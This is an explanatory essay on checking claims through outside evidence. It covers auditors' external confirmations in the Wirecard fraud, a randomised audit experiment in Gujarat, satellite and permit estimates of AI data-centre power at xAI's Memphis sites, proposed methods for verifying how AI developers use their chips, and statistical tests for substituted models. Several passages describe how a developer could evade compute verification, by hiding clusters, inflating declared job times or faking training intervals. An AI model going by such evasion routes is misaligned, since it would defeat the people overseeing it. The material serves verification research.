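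A company can forge documents, so the auditor also asks outsiders. External confirmation is evidence that an auditor obtains directly from a third party, such as a customer or a bank. The auditor chooses whom to ask, finds the address independently, sends the request and receives the reply, and the company's staff handle neither letter. Asking for a reply in every case is better than asking for one only if the figure is wrong, because silence could mean that the recipient agrees or that they never opened the letter. Leaving the amount blank for the customer to fill in is stricter still.

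Some replies will disagree with the books. Suppose one of the 60 customers says it owes only 60% of its invoice. Correcting that invoice isn't enough, because the sample represents the invoices that weren't checked. The best estimate of the total error is 0.4 ÷ 60 × €100 million, or about €0.7 million, but the usual formula puts the upper limit at about €6.2 million with 95% confidence. That is over the €5 million threshold, so the auditor has to test more invoices or ask the company to investigate and correct its books. The cause also matters, because an invoice that someone invented casts doubt on everything else that person handled, while a delivery recorded a day early is a minor error.

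### Reasonable and limited assurance

At the end, the auditor states a conclusion and how much work supports it. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor does enough testing to state directly that the accounts are fairly stated. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions managers and checks whether the figures look plausible, then says that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Companies often buy only limited assurance for their emissions figures, and a reader who sees the word "assured" may not notice the difference.

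Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability. The 95% in the example covers only bad luck in sampling, not the risk that the documents are forged. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, which is different from finding nothing wrong.

### Wirecard's €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the index of the country's 30 largest listed companies. In some markets it relied on partner firms to process card payments for customers it sent them, and it booked the fees as its own revenue. The partners supposedly paid much of what they owed Wirecard into accounts run by a trustee in Asia, as security against losses such as refunds to cardholders. By the end of 2019, Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in these accounts, about a quarter of its total assets.

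In spring 2019, the Financial Times reported, based on internal documents and whistleblowers' accounts, that three partners had produced about half of Wirecard's revenue and over 90% of its profits in 2016. In October it named 34 customers whose payments one partner had supposedly processed in 2017. Eight had shut down before they appeared in the records, and 15 others told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. The journalists had in effect done an external confirmation, without an auditor's right to see the contracts. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of customers.

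Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had meanwhile acted against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019, after the Financial Times's first reports that year sent the share price down, BaFin banned investors for two months from taking new short positions in Wirecard, which pay off when the share price falls. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers on suspicion of market manipulation. Prosecutors didn't drop the case against the journalists until September 2020.

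BaFin had a legitimate reason to look at the short sellers' trading, since people who gain from bad news may spread false news. But the short sellers' motive did not affect whether Wirecard's customers existed. BaFin asked a private accounting watchdog to examine Wirecard's books, but the watchdog had not finished when the company collapsed.

### What KPMG could not confirm

Wirecard's usual auditor was EY, but in October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired a rival firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows that little evidence had reached anyone except through Wirecard or its partners.

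For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could match only €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, and those came from Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion more, it had only letters in which the trustee stated a balance. Wirecard's accountants had written up the books from those letters, entering one lump sum each time, so the perfect match between the letters and the books was no evidence that the money existed.

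KPMG wanted the bank statements supporting the letters, but the trustee had quit in late 2019 and no longer answered. Wirecard said a new trustee had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG received copies of statements for accounts in the new trustee's name, but they didn't mention Wirecard. In March 2020, an employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG in person that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. EY also passed on scans of letters in which both banks appeared to confirm this. KPMG still insisted on hearing directly from the department at each bank that handles confirmation requests, but was told that the pandemic had delayed the replies.

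KPMG also checked the Financial Times' list and found that seven of the eight customers listed as closed seemed to have closed or stopped trading. Wirecard never supplied the real names behind the 34 labels for those years. For December 2019 it handed over more than 200 million transaction records, which matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. However, the records came from Wirecard's own platform, and KPMG had not yet compared them with payments into the trustee accounts or asked any merchants to confirm them.

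KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues existed. On the day it received the report, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no "incriminating evidence" of balance sheet forgery. A few days later, the company claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG had expressly written that its work was not an audit and gave no assurance on the accounts.

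### What the banks said

On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion and had found signs of "spurious balance confirmations" (Thomson, 2020, *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing*). Both Philippine banks had said the accounts did not exist and the confirmations were fraudulent, according to Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*. The governor of the Philippine central bank said that none of the missing money appeared to have entered the country. Wirecard admitted that the cash did not exist, then filed for insolvency a week after its announcement.

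The branch employee's answer shows that an auditor who goes to the bank can still ask the wrong person, since an employee may be mistaken or bribed. KPMG had also warned that it could not tell whether the copies it received were genuine. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The forgeries concerned a €50 million payment supposedly made from one of the trustee accounts. He denied involvement in the wider fraud.

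The Financial Times reported after the collapse that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not asked the first trustee's bank, in Singapore, for direct confirmation. EY said it had been the target of an elaborate fraud and that even a thorough audit may not uncover collusion. That defence is stronger for the forged Philippine letters than for the years when EY relied on the trustee. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

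### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Wirecard is a single case that nobody can rerun with a different auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on the effect of who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The court that set up the system barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the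 measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
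- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks, meaning a second inspection of a sample of what the auditor had reported. They remeasured 20% of the readings at the same places, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

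Even at a 20% back-check rate, an auditor who falsifies results at many plants will probably have at least one of them back-checked. If the auditor falsifies results at 15 plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that none is back-checked is only 3.5%.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers back-check plants under the usual system, without using the results to judge the auditors. This let them compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

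| Measure | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put dust emissions at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks that found dust emissions in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of audit readings within the limit over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual system, auditors reported dust emissions within the limit at 93% of plants, but back-checks found 59% of plants over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

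About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new system than in the other group. The fall came mainly from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within legal limits did not noticeably rise, because the reductions were concentrated at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear, since the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very high readings in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

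### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on accuracy pay. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, with no such jump in the other group. But the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else that changed that season could also explain the jump. They also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more careful.

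Auditor assignment, payment and back-checks probably depend on each other. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even when a fund pays the fee. Higher pay without back-checks gives auditors more money to keep or to share with the plant. An auditor whom a plant can't dismiss may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

The experiment lasted two years, and back-checkers might also begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. Pollution suits back-checking because an engineer can measure it again, but nobody can go back and watch how a company handled an accident.

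### The case for letting clients pay

Most companies still choose and pay their own auditors, for practical reasons. An auditor spends much of the first year learning a large client's systems, and a company that picks its auditor can look for one who knows the industry. Getting access is also easier. The auditor still has considerable power over a company that needs a signed opinion. Wirecard was paying EY for its audit, but EY refused to approve the accounts, and that brought the company down within a week.

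Auditors may also have to compensate people who relied on a bad opinion. Langenbucher describes a long dispute about how far this liability should go. Some scholars would hold auditors liable only for careless work and leave the rest to public supervision. Others want them to pay for missed fraud even when they were careful, perhaps up to a cap. The stricter rule encourages auditors to look harder, but it may also raise fees and drive auditors away from the risky companies that most need checking.

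Reputation sometimes gives auditors a reason to be accurate, too. In related research, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market, though false reporting was still common there.

Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, and these ratings show a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency appeared to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings.

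A common safeguard treats an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses this benchmark for auditors of AI companies. It would not have caught the most famous audit failure, Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron. The $52 million Andersen earned from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, was under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a huge client for the Houston office that did the work. A limit for each office or partner would better identify who is under pressure to keep a client.

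### Other ways to choose, pay and supervise auditors

A pooled fund stops a company from withholding an auditor's fee because of a bad report. It protects the auditor's independence only if someone other than the company also chooses the auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes this for AI assessors. If the companies that pay into the fund also control its board, they can still favour lenient assessors as a group.

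A public body can choose the auditor instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that this reduces conflicts of interest but can cause delays, and that an auditor who also sells the company other services still has a reason to please it. Private auditors may also get less access than public officials would. For complex companies, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year, so that the effort of learning the books isn't wasted. The public body also has to want the truth, and BaFin, for example, might not have sent its toughest auditor to Wirecard in 2019.

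Rotation forces a company to change auditors after a set period. A new auditor has no past opinions to defend and may ask for documents that the old one stopped requesting. But it also starts out knowing less, and a company that chooses the successor can choose another lenient one. Gujarat had a three-year limit the whole time auditors there were inventing readings. EU rules generally limit listed companies to ten years with the same auditor, and EY had audited Wirecard for about that long.

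Under public oversight, the company may still hire the auditor, but an outside body sets standards, inspects audits and punishes bad work. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for this purpose in 2002, after Enron's collapse. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the board's record to argue for a similar body for AI audits, with powers to discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Oversight is cheaper than replacing the whole audit market and lets auditors keep using what they know about a client.

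How much an overseer catches depends on what it inspects. A reviewer who reads the auditor's file can see that no bank wrote to the auditor directly, which would have been useful at Wirecard before 2019. But forged bank letters and made-up pollution readings look much like real ones in the file. To catch them, the reviewer has to write to the bank again or take another sample at the factory.

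## Checking claims about computing power

Auditors could ask a bank whether Wirecard's money existed, but they can't check an AI developer's computing power that way. Outsiders can still often estimate how much a developer has, because only a few companies make the most powerful chips, and running hundreds of thousands of them takes air permits, power lines and cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images. Outsiders have much more trouble finding out what the developer does with that computing power.

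### Four claims about compute

A developer's claims about its compute may cover how many chips it has, how much power they draw, how much computation went into training one model, or what it used the chips for, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Where evidence comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip makers' sales, filings for investors, a physical count | Whether the chips are running |
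| Power | Air permits, grid connections, satellite and thermal images, electricity meters | Often the actual draw, since most of these sources give only capacity |
| Computation in a training run | Number of chips and days, cloud providers' bills, workload logs | How efficiently the chips worked |
| Purpose | Workload logs, contracts, staff, re-running part of the work | Any chips missing from the logs |

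Sales records are useful because the buyer doesn't control them, but a sold chip may be sitting unused in a warehouse. A cloud provider that rents out chips knows how many each customer rented and for how long, so its bills could be used to check a claim about a training run. A workload log lists each job, the chips it used, and when it started and ended. Outsiders rarely see bills or logs, so most public checks are of the first two claims.

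### How Epoch AI sizes a data centre

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes estimates for about a hundred AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for permits. A permit for backup diesel generators usually gives their number and size, which often indicates how much power the company expects to need.

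The cooling equipment is the most useful thing in the images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more chips for long than it can cool. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment alone needs. Estimating it from cooling capacity requires dividing by a factor, because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI's method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for seven towers, almost exactly what a permit implied.

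If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses a method it trusts more:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 covers equipment outside the AI servers. If Epoch AI knows only the power, it works backwards, guessing the type of chip from what the owner has been buying.

The specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had tuned the model using the same data, so the model may do worse at new sites. Its general rule is that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings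 because they have no obvious external fans.

Other analysts can repeat the arithmetic more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

The estimates can also change quickly. Epoch AI raised its figure for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October 2026 and to 824 MW four days later, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It listed the first change as a revision and the second as construction progress. Someone checking a company's claim against these figures that week could have reached opposite conclusions on different days.

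### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owns Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated the data centre's IT power at about 946 MW, more than the average electricity demand of San Diego.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) bases the number on SpaceX's description of the site in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. The filing lists a first cluster whose servers need about 210 MW, a second that needs 220 MW, and a further expansion of over 400 MW. These add up to at least 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW.

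The company supplied the size, and Epoch AI used images mainly to work out when each stage was running. By June 2026 it could see enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough gas turbines for about 900 MW. The cooling figure is 10% below the headline estimate, well within the method's error. Images like these could expose a company that claimed twice its true capacity, but not one that exaggerated by 10%.

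They did expose a large exaggeration at the same site. In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. 3DTested, which carries a copy of the report, quotes Epoch AI as saying that the site could not run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power "even in winter conditions". Epoch AI's later timeline gives 239 MW of IT power for that month. Even if Musk meant the power of the whole facility, multiplying the IT power by 1.4 to estimate it gives only about 335 MW. His figure would have been about right in June.

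The filing's chip count is ambiguous too. It lists 110,000 "GB200 processors" in the first cluster, but Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a unit containing two AI chips. If the figure refers to units, the cluster would have 220,000 chips and its 210 MW would provide less than 1 kW per chip, which isn't enough to run the chip, let alone the rest of the server. Epoch AI therefore counts 110,000 chips, at about 1.9 kW each.

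Applying the general factor of 1.4 to 946 MW gives a range from about 676 to 1,324 MW. The true error may be smaller here, because the estimate starts from a chip count, but it's large enough to make rankings unreliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, showed that Colossus 2 had fallen to second place behind a 1,037 MW site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. A later edition of Epoch AI's directory listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and back in first place.

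All these figures are for capacity. Epoch AI says data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a 946 MW site would use about 570 to 760 MW.

### The turbines in Memphis

A dispute about an older xAI site nearby, Colossus 1, shows how outsiders can check whether equipment is running. In 2024 the local grid could not yet supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported early on that the turbines had no air permit and didn't need one because they were temporary.

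In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm working with local groups that opposed xAI's turbines, published aerial photographs of them. In *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, it counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, more than xAI had included in its permit applications. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, then spoke to xAI and said that there were indeed 35 turbines but only 15 were in use, according to WREG, a local television station.

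There was already reason to doubt that number. Epoch AI estimates, partly from Musk's statements, that Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips in February 2025. If each chip draws 1.4 kW and the rest of the facility adds 40%, the site would need about 390 MW at full load, or 235 to 315 MW at typical load. Fifteen turbines of average size produce about 180 MW. The company's claims about its chips and turbines were therefore hard to reconcile, unless many chips were idle, the 15 turbines were unusually large, or the grid was already supplying a lot of power.

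The law center then flew a photographer over the site with a handheld thermal camera, as Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes. The images indicated that more than 30 turbines were running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. A running turbine gives off far more heat than an idle one, so the mayor's figure was wrong for the moment of the flight. The camera could not show how hard each turbine was working, what had been running on the day the mayor spoke, or how much pollution the site produced. At a hearing on 25 April, residents blamed the site for cases of asthma and cancer. Many of their conditions predated xAI's arrival, as E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* notes, although the turbines' nitrogen oxides can make lung disease worse.

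xAI's replies did not depend on the number of turbines. Fortune (2025) reports that a company statement at a community meeting that month predicted over $100 million in tax revenue by the following year. Willison (2025) quotes E&E News on the legal defence, which was that "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year" without a permit. The law center argued that the turbines' total emissions made the site a major source of pollution, which needs a permit. Thermal images can't settle a disagreement about the law, but dated satellite images could at least show whether a turbine had stayed longer than 364 days. The first mobile generators arrived about four months before the site started up in September 2024, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres. Any of them still there in June 2025 would have been over the limit even on xAI's reading.

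In May 2025 the site got 150 MW from the grid. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced the connection, and Cleanview found the same figure in a document from the city's utility. The chamber also said that the temporary turbines for the project's first phase were being removed. That July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, but images showed 24 on site, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. That was 11 fewer than in April but nine more than the permit allowed. The extra turbines didn't necessarily break the chamber's promise, which covered only the first phase. The law center complained that the county was ignoring the turbines outside the permit.

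The argument moved to Mississippi when xAI put 27 turbines in Southaven, just across the state line, to power Colossus 2. Anyone who checked only Tennessee's air permits would have missed them. Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and found turbines running. This time the main dispute was about the law. Scientific American reports that Mississippi had decided portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disagreed and sued xAI in April 2026, which Earthjustice announced in *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. That month, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee complained in *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* that EPA had taken no action.

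### From power to computation

Once outsiders know a site's power, they can estimate how much computation it could do. FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, and

FLOP = (power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. That assumption is realistic for Nvidia's H100, since Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 in September 2024 was 139 MW for the equivalent of 100,000 of them. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 40% of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

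71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Most of these assumptions could be wrong. The table changes one at a time.

| What changes | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Power: 71 or 140 MW instead of 100 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of peak: 25% or 50% instead of 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Duration: 50 or 200 days instead of 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips: newer ones like those at Colossus 2, using 8-bit numbers | – | 8.0 × 10²⁶ |

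If every assumption is at its low end, the total is about 5.5 × 10²⁵. If every assumption is at its high end, it is 2.8 × 10²⁷, about 50 times as much. The errors would rarely all go in the same direction, but an estimate based on a power figure alone is clearly very uncertain.

The type of chip is the hardest of these to see from outside. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its view of which chips Huawei had installed at a site in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's power only changed from 199 to 197 MW, but its compute estimate fell by 45%. The New Carlisle site has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon uses different chips there.

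The calculation is better at refuting claims than at confirming them. Even at 100% of peak, the H100s in the example could do only 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If a developer said it had trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model there in that time with 16-bit numbers, either the claim would be wrong or the developer would have used other sites too. The calculation could not confirm a claim of 10²⁶, because almost any smaller figure would also be possible.

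A second estimate can start from the model. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). With a trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is barely within the example site's capacity. If a developer publishes its model's size, training data and training time, outsiders can check whether these figures are consistent with the site's power, but many developers publish none of them.

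None of this shows what the computation was for. The same chips can train one large model, train ten smaller ones, or answer customers' questions, and the power lines and coolers look the same from above in every case. It may also be unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, so treating the whole site as SpaceXAI's training capacity would overstate what that company had. Satellite images also can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise of 20% of its compute, since that depends on which projects got the chips.

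### How to test a declaration of use

To learn what the chips did, someone has to ask the developer and then test the answer. Most of the detailed proposals come from research on treaties between governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that verifiers must check that declarations of how chips were used are true and that there are no undeclared uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey many of the same methods and say that most need years of development.

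**Chip inventories.** Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately if they had access. Alternatively, inspectors can check a chip's location remotely by having it answer signals from servers in known places. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. But the chip signs its reply with a stored secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

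In **compute accounting**, verifiers multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtract the chip-hours they have checked, and estimate what the developer could have done with the rest. Suppose they have accounted for 90% of the chip-hours at the 100 MW site. The other 10% could have produced about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which rules out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the site, but not one of 10²⁵. Over a full year, the missing 10% could reach 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the unexplained share has to be smaller over a longer period to keep the same limit on secret training.

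A developer can also hide work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. If a job needed 60 million chip-hours and the developer declares 100 million, it can use the other 40 million in secret. Verifiers therefore need to know how fast an efficient version of each job would run, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

**Power and network monitoring.** Power meters can show whether chips were busy when the log lists them as idle. Telling training from other work by power use alone is much harder, because a cheating developer can disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think it might be feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code to see what each kind of job looks like on the meter. A network tap gives more detail by intercepting the data that chips send each other, which verifiers could compare with the declared work. Baker and colleagues say researchers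 still have to design suitable taps, or find existing ones, and work out how to analyse the data.

Another option is to limit the connections between chips instead of watching them. To train a model, thousands of chips must repeatedly exchange huge updates, while answering a question only requires sending a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one update at two bytes per parameter is 200 GB. Sending it over a link of 10 MB per second would take more than five hours, and training needs many thousands of updates. The same link could carry text for a very large number of users. Scher and Thiergart think this approach needs physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the developer's code. The limit would become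 less effective if researchers found ways to train with much smaller updates.

**Partial re-running.** During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. A verifier picks some intervals at random, loads the saved copy, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If a developer had faked 50 of 1,000 intervals, re-running 60 chosen at random would very probably catch it, and would use about 6% of the original compute.

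The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the verifier has to allow some difference without letting a fake through. A cheater may also be able to design code or data that passes the check. The verifier needs the developer's most valuable secrets, so the work has to be re-run in a data centre that both sides trust, which would be difficult to build for rival governments.

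**Secure hardware.** Chips could keep tamper-proof records of what they run. Many chips already have some of the features this needs, such as a check that only approved software starts up, because these also protect against hackers. Baker and colleagues say this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but governments may not trust the suppliers and may have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a separate secure processor attached to each chip, which could, for example, compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

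| Method | Does it work now? | What happens if some chips are undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Yes with physical access; remote checks need development | Inspectors never count them |
| Power and network monitoring | Meters exist; reliable analysis needs development | They run without meters or taps |
| Limited connections | Nearly, after minor changes | They can train at full speed |
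| Partial re-running | Needs trusted data centres and better tests | The secret work is never in the sample |
| Secure hardware | Some features exist; strong versions need development | Chips without the features keep no trustworthy record |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Someone who knows about them may talk |

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, three of them technical and three based on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But their working paper relies on existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and many of the technologies don't exist yet. They also warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation or give too much power to whoever runs it, so they would limit verification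 to work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

### Looking for undeclared compute

Even perfect checks of declared chips are worth little if a developer has enough undeclared chips elsewhere. Epoch AI compared its list of data centres with its database of chip sales and estimated that the list covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since much of it is probably in smaller sites, sites outside the United States, or sites that Epoch AI hasn't yet studied. But someone who wanted to hide a cluster would not need a data centre as large as xAI's Colossus.

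Fifteen sites with 5,000 chips each would have slightly more chips than the 100 MW site in the example. Each would need only about 7 MW, far below the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch AI usually lists a site. Training one model across all 15 would be slower because data has to travel between them, but Scher and Thiergart expect the technology for this to improve. They would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number produced with the number in declared data centres. Smuggled chips, and those sold before the counting began, would still be a problem.

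These proposals assume that a government with spies, its own laws and a large budget is trying to cheat. A company would find it harder to hide a large cluster, because chip makers, landlords, lenders and electricity suppliers have records of dealing with it, and a regulator could demand many of those records. Scher and Thiergart say that many of their methods would also work for domestic regulation, though they leave a detailed study of less capable cheats to future research. Bills from cloud providers may be enough to find chips that a developer left out of its declaration, without any new hardware.

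## Checking claims about deployment and incidents

A cloud provider's bill can show that a developer rented 10,000 chips for a month, but not which model ran on them or whether that model broke into another company's computers. Developers make separate claims about which model they serve, who has access to it, how their own staff use it, and what harm it has caused or unauthorised actions it has taken. Evidence on one of these claims is often useless for checking the others. For example, customers can use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards in tests in July 2026, so customers' experience of the model was a poor guide to what it did in those tests.

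Several kinds of outsider hold part of the evidence:

- Customers see the answers to their own requests, but not what other customers get or which models the developer keeps for itself.
- Cloud hosts know which accounts rented which machines, and when.
- Affected organisations have logs of what happened on their systems, though often not of who did it.
- Network providers can record which addresses exchanged data and how much, but encryption usually hides the content.
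- Governments can collect reports from several victims, and some can demand documents.

The developer has most of the remaining information, including what it told a model to do and the steps the model took. Claims about access are especially hard to check from outside. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions that OpenAI has given one group of customers access to a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber. Someone outside that group can test whether OpenAI refuses them access, but the test doesn't show who else has it.

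### Is this the advertised model?

A company that sells access to a model can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores its parameters less precisely. One answer won't reveal the substitution because a model's output is partly random, so the customer has to compare many answers from the service with many from a copy known to be genuine.

Suppose a customer asks for a random colour, and the genuine model answers "blue" 50% of the time while a substitute answers "blue" 20% of the time. About 40 answers from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the substitute answers "blue" 40% of the time, the customer needs about 390 answers from each for the same reliability.

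Real tests use whole passages of text. One method scores how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same character, and then calculates

difference = average similarity among genuine answers + average similarity among the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often a difference that large appears.

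In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) tried this method on Meta's Llama models, whose parameters are public. They first tested models they had altered themselves, for example by compressing them. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across the alterations was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's originals. At a false alarm rate of 5%, one or two of 31 services running the original models would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

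A real difference could come from a software bug or an undisclosed setting, so it doesn't prove fraud. The method also needs a genuine copy of the model, which customers don't have for models like GPT-5.6 Sol. They can compare answers saved one month with the next month's, but that shows only whether the service changed, not whether it was ever the advertised model.

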